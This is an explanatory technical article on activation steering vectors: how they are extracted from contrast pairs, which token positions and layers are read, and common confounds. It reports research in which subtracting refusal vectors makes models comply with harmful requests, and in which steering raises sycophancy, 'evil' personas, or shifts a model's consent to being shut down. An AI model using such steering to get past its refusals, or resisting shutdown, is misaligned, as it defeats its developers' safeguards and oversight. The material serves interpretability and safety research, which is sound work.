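# Activation steering vectors: how they are extracted, where they are read, and which layers they are applied to

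## What a steering vector is and how one is made

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations, while the model runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) prompted a model with "I hate you because". Without intervention, the model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". When they added a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate" partway through the computation, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

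Making such a vector takes little computation, usually much less than retraining the model, but it requires access to the model's internals. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, points out that nobody can steer this way through a chat interface, because the method changes the model's internal state at every step of generation.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each layer uses attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones, then uses a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) to transform the vector at each token separately. After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding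 turns the vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

What makes steering possible is that layers add to these vectors instead of replacing them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have put out. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does this at token position $t$:

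$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{attn}_\ell(h_{\ell,\le t}), \qquad h_{\ell+1,t} = \tilde{h}_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{mlp}_\ell(\tilde{h}_{\ell,t})$$

The activation $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers the model holds for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Each list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, and large models can have tens of thousands. Each token has one list per layer, so a twenty-token prompt in a forty-layer model produces 800 lists.

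Whatever is added to the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector added at layer 13 reaches every later layer. Attention can also carry its effects to later tokens. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do cancel parts of the sum, as a kind of memory management.

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. A chat template converts the messages into that sequence, usually by inserting special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. These tokens can differ even between models that share a base model, as they do for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Many templates can also append a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue writing the user's message.

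These markers are also tokens, with their own activations. The tokens between the user's text and the answer are a natural place to read what the model is about to do. The number of these tokens varies between models, and Akar notes that this can change which position is best for extracting a vector.

### The intervention

Written with its layer and token position, additive steering is one line:

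$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v$$

Steering adds the vector $v$, multiplied by the steering strength $\alpha$, to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the remaining layers run on the result. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away, and $\alpha = 0$ has no effect.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) gives an example of a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 calls this a great idea when the vector is added at a strength of 2, but at −2 it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar and fat.

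The strength is harder to interpret than it looks, because activations differ in length (in the geometric sense, the square root of the sum of squares). *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that their length varies considerably with depth and between model families, so that one fixed $\alpha$ would be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Its remedy is to state the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

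$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha \,\lVert h_{\ell,t} \rVert \,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the vector rescaled to length one. An $\alpha$ of 0.3 then means a push 30 per cent as long as the activation it lands on. Plenty of work still uses the plain form. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses strengths of 4, 8 and 12, and had to scale up further in one setting where the activations were much longer. A strength of 8 in one paper and 0.4 in another may describe pushes of similar size, or may not.

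Even when the size of a steering vector is known, its effect on the output varies. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect depends on the activation the vector is added to and on what the later layers compute from the result.

### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers each, and the target behaviour is agreeing with a user who is wrong. We use two contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that are alike except that one shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. In the first pair, the user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and in the second, that spiders are insects. In each pair, one version ends with the assistant agreeing and the other with the assistant correcting the claim. We run all four texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each, at one chosen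 layer. The values in this example are invented.

| Contrast pair | Assistant agrees | Assistant corrects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Spiders | (2, 5) | (1, 6) | (1, −1) |
| Average | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) |

The steering vector is the average of the differences, $v = (2, 0)$. Subtracting the average of the "corrects" column from the average of the "agrees" column gives the same answer, which is why the method goes by the name of mean difference. For $N$ pairs:

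$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Suppose a new user makes a new mistake, and the activation at the chosen layer is (1, 4). With $\alpha = 1$ it becomes (1, 4) + (2, 0) = (3, 4), whose first number matches the average of the agreeing examples. With $\alpha = -1$ it becomes (−1, 4), whose first number is lower than in any of the four examples. A larger push in that direction would move it further from anything the model produced by itself. In real models, Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they limited the range. Both pushes here are already large on the relative scale. The original activation has length 4.1 and the vector has length 2, so the strength is about 0.49.

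The second number rose by 1 in the Sydney pair and fell by 1 in the spider pair, so its average change is zero. Averaging tends to cancel differences that are peculiar to individual pairs. The numbers in this example were chosen to cancel neatly. With two real pairs that would be luck, but with several hundred it is reasonable to expect such differences to cancel. A difference that runs the same way in every pair does not cancel. If every agreeing answer had also been shorter than its partner, the vector (2, 0) might be a direction for short answers, and the calculation would not show this.

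### The choices behind the vector

Whoever made the vector had to choose every entry in that table. They chose the extraction data, which here consists of the two mistakes and the wording of the answers. They also chose the readout, which is the rule for which tokens to read. They read the last token, but could have read another or averaged over all of them. They then calculated the mean difference rather than something else, such as a principal component or the weights of a linear probe. They had to choose which layer to read from, which layer or layers to add the vector to (these can be different from the one they read), and how strongly to apply it. A careful person would also choose a fresh set of mistakes on which to test the result.

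Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, have a compact notation for the first few of these. A rule $c$ supplies the text, a readout $\rho$ picks or combines token positions, and a calculation $g$ turns the resulting positive and negative activations, $S^{+}$ and $S^{-}$, into a vector:

$$v = g(S^{+}, S^{-})$$

Steering researchers have mostly debated $g$ and how to add the vector afterwards. Ye and colleagues kept the downstream procedure fixed, changed only the text and the readout, and found that how well steering worked changed substantially.

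*From Behavior to Mechanism*, an August 2026 preprint, builds a steering vector for responses that its classification labels "derail". It reads activations at layer 40, at the position where the response begins, then subtracts the average for the other items from the average for the derail items and rescales the difference to length one. It adds the vector at every token position in the same layer, which leaves half of the network to act on the change. The model always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't affect the comparison, and a run at steering strength $\alpha = 0$ serves as the control. The paper uses half of the 100 items for training and the other half for testing.

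### Where the method came from

The first steering vectors were optimised directly rather than derived from examples of a behaviour. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether a single added vector could make a frozen model produce a particular sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers. For each target sentence, they started with a vector of random numbers and used gradient descent to adjust it repeatedly in the direction that raised the probability the model gave to the sentence.

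Adding vectors at layer 6 or 7, in the middle of the network, reproduced the target text almost perfectly. These vectors scored above 99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the target text and has a maximum of 100, even when the researchers added them only at the first step. Vectors added at the embedding scored 34, and vectors added just before the output scored 7.

They then found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They added the difference to the vector of a new sentence to flip its sentiment. This performed comparably to a model built for the task, but the results were uneven. "The taste is excellent!" did not change at a scale of 1, became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. This method already used the subtraction of averages shown in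 the table above, but each vector needed its own optimisation run.

Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, needs no optimisation and uses one pair of prompts. They pad the two prompts to equal length, run each through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract one set from the other. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, aligned to a chosen token position. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90 per cent of continuations discussed weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

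Weddings are an easy topic to steer toward, since a few wedding-related words are enough to count as success. The effect was smaller on a standard test of toxic continuations. The toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, an older open model, but the text became less fluent. In a later version of the paper, the score for LLaMA-3 fell from 0.114 to 0.108.

A vector made from a single contrast pair includes all of that pair's quirks, because there are no other pairs to average them out. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that Activation Addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and they averaged over hundreds of contrast pairs to reduce the noise. Slightly earlier, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) had also used larger collections. Its method is to design a set of inputs that bring out a concept, collect the activations, and fit a linear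 direction to them. Most later work also uses many examples.

### The assumption of linear directions

Steering with a vector assumes that a behaviour corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction, so that moving an activation in that direction gives more of the behaviour, whatever the starting point. This idea is older than transformers. In early word embeddings, the step from "king" to "queen" was close to the step from "man" to "woman", so one gender vector could serve for both. The idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that a substantial fraction of the literature, including work on steering vectors, uses the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

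The hypothesis has a strong form (all the features a network uses are directions) and a weak form (some are). Lee and colleagues collect several counterexamples to the strong form. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the differences for the pairs Monday–Tuesday, Tuesday–Wednesday and so on, back round to Monday, add up to zero. The mean difference is therefore also zero, so it gives no vector for "one day later" at any strength $\alpha$.

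The weak form is a much safer claim, but it is also much less useful to anyone planning to steer, because finding a direction for sentiment doesn't show that there is one for refusal. Theory doesn't settle the question either. According to Lee and colleagues, the best-known mathematical arguments for linear directions apply only to a model's last layer, while people usually add steering vectors somewhere in the middle.

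Finding a direction also depends on how the experimenter defines the feature. The survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Its activations had a direction for the contrast between the current player's pieces and the opponent's, and linear classifiers could tell these apart 99 per cent of the time. The researchers had first tested the contrast between black and white pieces, where linear classifiers were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation.

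Linear directions can be useful even when a model's representations are curved. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a Qwen model compares two numbers, and found that linear directions play a causal part in the comparison although the numbers lie on a curved surface in activation space. The usefulness of a steering vector therefore depends on how well a straight line approximates the given behaviour, which varies. Earlier studies had found that steering works on average for many behaviours, but backfires on some individual inputs and barely moves certain behaviours. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality, and attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. That is plausible, but his evidence is correlational,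 and a poor set of contrast pairs can also yield a vector that fails.

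## The examples a vector is extracted from

A contrast pair is useful because of what its two halves have in common. To see why, treat each activation as a sum of parts. Real models mix the parts together as they go, so this is a simplification, but it shows what the subtraction does:

$$h_i^{+} = s_i + b + e_i^{+}, \qquad h_i^{-} = s_i + e_i^{-}$$

Here $s_i$ is everything the two halves of pair $i$ share, such as the question and its topic. The target behaviour is $b$, and $e_i^{+}$ and $e_i^{-}$ are whatever else differs between the halves. The mean difference is then

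$$v = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(e_i^{+} - e_i^{-}\right)$$

Subtracting the activations of one example in a pair from those of the other removes what the two share, even when the question is unusual. The averaged vector still includes any unintended difference that averaging doesn't cancel, such as the examples on one side always being longer.

Pairing the examples ensures that the same questions appear in both the positive and negative sets, though the calculation doesn't require pairing. If the positive examples were about medicine and the negative ones about football, $v$ would also contain a direction from football to medicine.

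### Multiple-choice pairs

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), developed by Panickssery and colleagues, uses very closely matched pairs. Each item is a question followed by two answers, marked (A) and (B). One item tests corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. The question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. In answer (A) the model consents, and in answer (B) it does not. The researchers run the question and both options through the model twice, once ending with the letter A and once with B. The two texts are identical up to that letter, and the researchers read the activations there.

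A single letter can represent a behaviour because both answers appear earlier in the text, and attention can link the letter to the answer it selects. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting Llama 2 continue writing after the letter. In one sycophancy item, a devout Sikh asks which of two views the assistant agrees with more. After the letter for the flattering answer, the model wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree". After the other letter, it wrote that there are many other spiritual paths.

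| Behaviour | Source of the questions | Pairs for extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | Anthropic, written by people | 360 |
| Corrigibility | Anthropic, written by people | 290 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) | Anthropic, written by people | 950 |
| Survival instinct | Anthropic, written by people | 903 |
| Sycophancy | Two Anthropic sets, on language processing and on politics | 1,000 |
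| Hallucination | Generated with GPT-4 | 1,000 |
| Refusal | Generated with GPT-4 | 408 |

They kept another 50 questions per behaviour for testing. The hallucination set mixes two kinds of question. One example asks whether the Marauder's Map from Harry Potter played a role in the United States entering the First World War. Another assumes that it did and asks for the evidence. Mixing the two makes the vector less likely to represent only the acceptance of false premises.

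The answers labelled positive in a set can show the opposite of the behaviour the set is named after. When Panickssery and colleagues added their Survival Instinct vector to Llama 2, its reply to a user included "feel free to unplug me", and when they subtracted the vector, the reply withheld consent. Their positive system prompt for this behaviour also describes a model that is happy to be turned off. Anyone who relied on the name and added the vector to strengthen the survival instinct would therefore weaken it.

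### Opposed instructions and question templates

Chat models mostly write paragraphs, so single-letter answers to quiz questions are a narrow sample of their behaviour. Vectors can instead be extracted from responses the model writes in its own words. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline for this. A researcher supplies a trait's name, such as "evil", and a description. The pipeline generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and the model responds to them. The vector is the difference between the activations for responses that show the trait and those for responses that do not. The researchers ran the pipeline on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

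As an invented example, a model might answer the same question about a rude colleague twice, once with an instruction to be cruel and once with an instruction to be kind. A person or another model then has to sort the responses by their content before the averaging starts, because a chat model told to be cruel may well refuse. Leaving that refusal among the cruel responses would pull the vector towards refusing.

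The two responses in a pair are matched much less closely than in CAA, and can differ in every word, in length and in layout. The instruction also stays in the context, and attention can carry traces of it to every later token, so part of the vector may reflect having received an unusual instruction. Anthropic validated the vectors by steering with them. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. This is good evidence that each vector contains its trait, but it doesn't show what else the vector contains.

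Zou and colleagues had earlier used templates that control the wording more tightly. In a template for what they call a function, such as honesty, the user's message combines an instruction with either an experimental prompt that requires the function or a reference prompt that does not, and an assistant output follows. The instruction and output can be the same with both prompts, so that the responses do not differ in wording. However, an output written to suit one prompt may read oddly after the other.

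Zou and colleagues use a different template for concepts. For happiness, the prompt would tell the model to consider the amount of happiness in a passage, give the passage, and break off after "The amount of happiness is". The activations at that point should reflect the model's estimate. They found that vivid passages alone did not guarantee a clear response in the activations. With the template around them, even unlabelled passages could work, including ones the model had written itself. They left labels out by default, partly to avoid importing the annotators' biases. Without labels, there are no positive and negative groups to average, so the direction has to come from how the activations vary, and the experimenter must then check that the variation is about happiness.

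### Examples without natural partners

Some behaviours have no obvious opposite. For example, reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, sometimes abandon one approach and try another, and it is hard to write the same chain without the switch. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead compared examples of each behaviour with the whole dataset. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, collected reasoning chains from small versions of DeepSeek-R1, and had GPT-4o label the passages where the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over the labelled passages.

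It sounds wrong to leave the positive examples in the comparison group, but it does little harm. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the data shows the behaviour, and both averages count the data in the same way. Then the overall average is $f\mu_{+} + (1-f)\mu_{\text{rest}}$, and

$$\mu_{+} - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-f)\,(\mu_{+} - \mu_{\text{rest}})$$

The vector has the same direction as the difference between the behaviour and everything else, but is shorter. The length doesn't matter here because Venhoff and colleagues rescaled their vectors. A bigger worry is that backtracking passages probably come later in the chain of thought than the average passage, occur on harder tasks, and open with words like "Wait". These features can end up in the vector because the backtracking passages aren't paired with similar text that would cancel them out. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors produced more backtracking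 and uncertainty, and subtracting them produced less. The same would happen if the effect came partly from a direction for writing "Wait".

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to create pairs from datasets whose items have no natural partners. One contrast sets biomedical questions and answers against Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and another sets very unsafe answers against safe ones. Each dataset contributes 8,192 prompts with responses. They run everything through the model, match each token's activation on the positive side with the negative-side activation in the same batch that is closest in angle, and subtract. The idea is that an activation holds information about both the token and its context. If a token in an unsafe answer is paired with a similar token from a safe answer, subtraction should remove the token and leave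 the difference in context.

The same negative activation can be paired with several positive ones, so the matching gives more weight to negative examples that resemble the positive ones and drops those that resemble none. The matching also carries a risk, because it compares whole activations, including the part that reflects the behaviour, and so favours partners that are already close to the positive example in the respect the experimenter wants to isolate.

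Hiramatsu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the differences instead of averaging them. This small network learns to rebuild each difference from a few directions out of a limited set, and the researchers then try to identify what each direction does. They found that the ordinary mean-difference vector for unsafe answers included components related to rejecting requests, and that removing those components changed the model's behaviour. So a vector that its makers would have labelled "unsafe" was a mixture, as one would expect when the two datasets differ in many ways.

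### Unwanted differences

In CAA's format, the letters themselves are the most obvious unwanted difference. The letter A and the letter B have different activations whatever they stand for. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the answer showing the behaviour is A, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the average contributions of the two letters. The positive side contains $p\,a_A + (1-p)\,a_B$, the negative side contains the reverse, and what remains in the vector is

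$$(2p-1)\,(a_A - a_B)$$

If A always marks the answer that shows the behaviour, the vector contains the whole difference between the two letters. If A marks that answer in 60 per cent of the examples, a fifth of the difference remains, and at 50 per cent none does. It therefore makes sense to assign the letters at random or, better, to balance them exactly, although balancing them does not guarantee that steering works equally well whichever letter marks the behaviour.

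Panickssery and colleagues randomised the answer letters in two benchmark tests. They describe checking the extraction data by reducing the activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis and plotting them. The points always separate by letter. If the dataset captures the behaviour, they should also separate by whether the answer shows it. For the refusal questions in the smaller Llama 2, this second grouping was absent at layer 9 and clear at layer 10, about a third of the way through the model.

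The plot takes little work and is worth making, but it can catch only some failures. If the points group by letter alone, the dataset is probably useless at that layer. If they also group by behaviour, the cause may be something else that always accompanies the behaviour. In the question about slang, the corrigible answer begins with "Yes" and the other with "No". *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the power-seeking answer also begins with "Yes". A dataset of such questions could produce a vector for saying yes, even though its plot would show the points clearly grouped by behaviour. Shuffling the letters doesn't help, because the "Yes" moves with the answer. Rewording half of the questions so that the behaviour calls for a "No" fixes this, for instance by asking whether the model would object to the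 change.

Topic and length cause similar problems in data collected for other purposes. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, build refusal vectors from public safety datasets, which pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. In one dataset, a refusal is a single apologetic sentence, while a typical helpful answer recommends and describes a film. They read activations at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, so differences between the responses cannot directly affect the vector. But the requests also differ, so a vector meant to represent refusal may also represent having received a harmful request. This matters because, as Bodin and colleagues note, other researchers have found that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

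Using the same question in both examples of a pair does not always isolate the intended behavior. Bodin and colleagues reprint a pair from CAA's refusal data that asks "What is your dream job?" One answer explains that an AI system has no career aspirations, and the other begins "My dream job would be a conductor". The pair contrasts declining with answering, but it also contrasts speaking as an AI with speaking as a human.

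Format is the hardest of these to notice because it is often the same across the whole dataset. If every example is a two-option quiz, the format is present in both sets of examples and cancels in the subtraction, as it should. But the vector then comes only from activations on quizzes, and the same behaviour in ordinary conversation may correspond to a slightly different direction.

### How many examples, and how varied

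If the pairs are independent, the random error in a mean difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Going from one pair to a hundred cuts the error to a tenth, and going on to a thousand reduces it only by a further factor of about three.

Hao and colleagues measured how the number of examples affects steering in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions from the same family as CAA's. Vectors from 160 examples performed almost identically to vectors from the full training set, which was about five times as large. They then tried smaller sets, starting with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples, and found that the gains levelled off at around 80 to 100. These results are averages over all the behaviours they tested, some of which were much easier to steer than others.

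Very small sets also damage the model. The following figures show the average change in the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with the unsteered model:

| Examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 34 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7% | −8.9% | −4.8% | +3.2% | +3.6% | +3.4% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0% | −31.6% | −17.3% | −9.0% | −9.3% | −8.4% | −8.4% |

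Most of the harm has gone by five examples. A plausible reason is that adding one pair's peculiarities to unrelated text disrupts it.

A hundred examples is a reasonable starting point for this kind of data, but not a general rule. CAA's results show that the number of examples alone can be a poor predictor of a vector's effect. In the larger of the two Llama 2 models tested, the corrigibility vector, extracted from 290 pairs, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The sycophancy vector, extracted from 1,000 pairs, slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

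Hao and colleagues did not test the variety of examples separately from their number, so the evidence on variety is indirect. They wrote 540 new questions of the kind users might ask, some offering a choice and some open-ended. Vectors that had worked on held-out questions from the original dataset had no obvious effect on these. Vectors extracted from a single pair of descriptions, such as one about maximising control over decisions and one about deferring to humans for power-seeking, did not transfer well to the multiple-choice questions. Panickssery and colleagues had found better transfer from multiple-choice data to open-ended answers, but they made most of their open-ended prompts by removing the answer options from held-out questions, which is a much smaller change from the original data.

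More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped Hao and colleagues, since their results had already levelled off. A thousand questions from one template may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent examples. It seems sensible to vary topic, phrasing, length, and whether the behaviour calls for a yes or a no, so that these stay out of the vector.

### The model's own training data

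Bodin and colleagues instead propose extracting a refusal vector from the data from which the model learned when to refuse. They reason that this data should give the best vector. They also prove that such a vector crosses the boundary between refusing and complying by the shortest route, assuming that the activations form a symmetrical cloud and that the boundary is perpendicular to one of its axes.

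They tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B, a model with public training data, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the datasets involved. They extracted each vector from 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers. They added it on harmless requests to see whether the model would refuse them (over-refusal), and subtracted it on harmful ones to see whether the model would comply. A request counts as flipped if at least one of the strengths they tried changed the response as intended without turning it into gibberish. The table gives the percentage of requests flipped.

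| Dataset | In Tülu's training data? | Tülu, over-refusal | Tülu, compliance | Llama, over-refusal | Llama, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 93.6 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 99.3 | 91.9 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| CoCoNot | Refusals only | 99.7 | 85.2 | 94.6 | 78.8 |
| CoCoNot, left out | No | 99.3 | 86.2 | 93.5 | 83.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 100 | 46.0 | 81.7 | 51.7 |
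| HH-RLHF | No | 100 | 95.4 | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 100 | 85.8 | 96.3 | 62.5 |

Vectors extracted from Tülu's own training data show no advantage on over-refusal. All seven vectors flip at least 99 per cent of the harmless requests, and the three that flip all of them come from data outside the training set. With scores this close to 100 per cent, the test could hardly have detected an advantage.

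On compliance, averaged over both directions, the three datasets Tülu trained on score about 0.07 higher than the other four on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because Do-Not-Answer scores poorly. The lead is larger on Llama, about 0.09, although Llama is not known to have trained on any of the datasets. If familiarity explained the lead, it should have been larger on Tülu. The CoCoNot rows give the closest comparison, because their refusals come from the same collection and differ in whether Tülu trained on them. On Tülu, the refusals in its training data score 0.924 overall, and those left out score 0.928. Another CoCoNot vector, with both the refusals and the helpful answers taken from Tülu's training data, scored only 0.658.

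The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of dataset matters, but little evidence that the model's own training data is the right choice, because WildGuardMix may simply be a good dataset. The results also depend on which direction the experimenter tests. All seven datasets seemed interchangeable when used to make Tülu refuse more, but Do-Not-Answer was about half as effective as the best of them at making the model comply.

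For models with secret training data, Bodin and colleagues suggest scoring candidate examples by how likely the model is to have trained on them, and keeping the top 128 of each kind. On Tülu this beat random selection by 0.009 to 0.014, though the margin of error for at least one of the scores includes zero. On Llama it did worse than random selection, in one case far worse, with a score of 0.489 against an average of 0.943. In that case, WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the 128 refusals and 74 of the 128 helpful answers, while CoCoNot supplied 41 of the refusals and 5 of the helpful answers. Because the two sets drew on the datasets in such different proportions, the resulting vector partly captured the difference between datasets.

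## Which token positions are read

The calculation of a steering vector needs one list of numbers per text, and the readout supplies it. For a text of $T$ tokens, the readout $\rho$ takes all the activations at the extraction layer $\ell$ and returns a single vector:

$$s_\ell = \rho(h_{\ell,1}, \ldots, h_{\ell,T})$$

Most readouts are averages over some set of positions $P$:

$$\rho_P = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} h_{\ell,t}$$

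The formula gives the last-token readout if $P$ contains only the last position, and a mean over the response or the whole text if $P$ contains every position in it. Max pooling doesn't fit the formula, because it takes the largest value of each signal across the tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that max pooling picks up signals present in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers.

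### What each position can hold

In a model that writes from left to right, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activation can't reflect later text, which makes early tokens poor places to read. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that tokens before the user's instruction can also work in diffusion models, where attention covers the whole text.

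The last token of the prompt can attend to everything the user wrote, and the model computes the first token of its answer at that position. In a chat model, this token usually belongs to the template, for example a line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Both prompts in a contrast pair then end in the same token, so subtracting their activations removes what is specific to that token. The remaining difference must have come from earlier in the text through attention.

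Activations at nearby token positions can encode different information. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token after it. Activations group by whether the request is harmful at the first position, and by whether the model refuses at the second. Deleting the template tokens after the instruction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 85.3 per cent in Llama 2 and from 96.0 to 58.9 per cent in Llama 3. In a task designed to separate the harmfulness and refusal directions, steering with each one changed the model's replies in opposite ways. Reading activations a few tokens too early may therefore produce a harmfulness vector instead of a refusal vector.

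In CAA, the two texts in a pair differ only in the final answer letter, so under left-to-right attention all the earlier activations are identical and cancel exactly. Averaging over the whole text would therefore give

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(h_{\ell,T}^{+} - h_{\ell,T}^{-}\right)$$

which is the last-token difference made $T$ times shorter. The choice between the two readouts matters only when the texts diverge earlier.

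When responses are free-form, the two texts in a contrastive pair diverge earlier. Each response token's activation reflects the prompt, the response so far and the model's computation for predicting the next token. Averaging over the response makes the vector depend less on any particular word, but it also weakens brief signals. A signal that appears in 5 of 100 tokens has only a twentieth of its strength in the average. Averaging over the whole text also includes the instruction, so the words "be cruel" and "be kind" contribute to the vector directly.

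Papers that extract persona vectors read them at different token positions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes them at the end of the prompt, at the first generated token and as an average over the response. It uses the end-of-prompt version in all its experiments because that position captures the model's state before it generates anything. *Persona Matters* (2026) also computes three versions but uses the average over the response, to match its existing code. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also averages over the response, using Qwen 2.5-7B, one of the two models in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*.

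### A comparison with everything else fixed

Ye and colleagues compared these choices in a July 2026 preprint. They tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20 targets in four families. Eleven targets are things for the model to mention, such as dogs, coffee or music. Seven are moods and styles, such as anger, flattery or heavy use of emoji. The last two are refusing every question and giving nonsensical answers.

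Each vector was built from 16 source prompts. The steered model then answered unrelated questions such as "What supports creativity?" Another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged whether each answer showed the target and was still readable. An answer that only repeated "cat cat cat" counted as a failure.

The source text was a prompt (an instruction to show the behaviour, followed by a question), the same prompt with an answer that shows the behaviour, or the answer with no prompt. For each text, they either took the activations at the last token or averaged them over all tokens. They calculated vectors from these activations in five ways, or four on Qwen because they found no suitable sparse autoencoder for it. For every combination, they searched over extraction layers, steering layers and steering strengths, and kept the best score. The table gives the share of successful answers, averaged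 over the calculations and the four families.

| Source text | Readout | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
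| Answer only | Mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The answer on its own does worst, although it is the only source that consists entirely of the target behaviour. The table doesn't support a general preference for the last token. With the prompt alone, the last token comes just before the model answers, and it beats the mean by 0.143. Once the answer is included, the last token comes just before the model stops, and the mean beats it by 0.178.

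For Gemma, Ye and colleagues also give results for each calculation separately. These are the scores for the mean difference:

| Source text | Readout | Refusal | Nonsense | Things to mention | Persona and style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.537 | 0.886 | 0.709 | 0.934 | 0.767 |
| Prompt only | Mean | 0.050 | 0.957 | 0.611 | 0.954 | 0.643 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.037 | 0.971 | 0.847 | 0.690 | 0.637 |
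| Prompt and answer | Mean | 0.475 | 0.957 | 0.742 | 0.969 | 0.786 |
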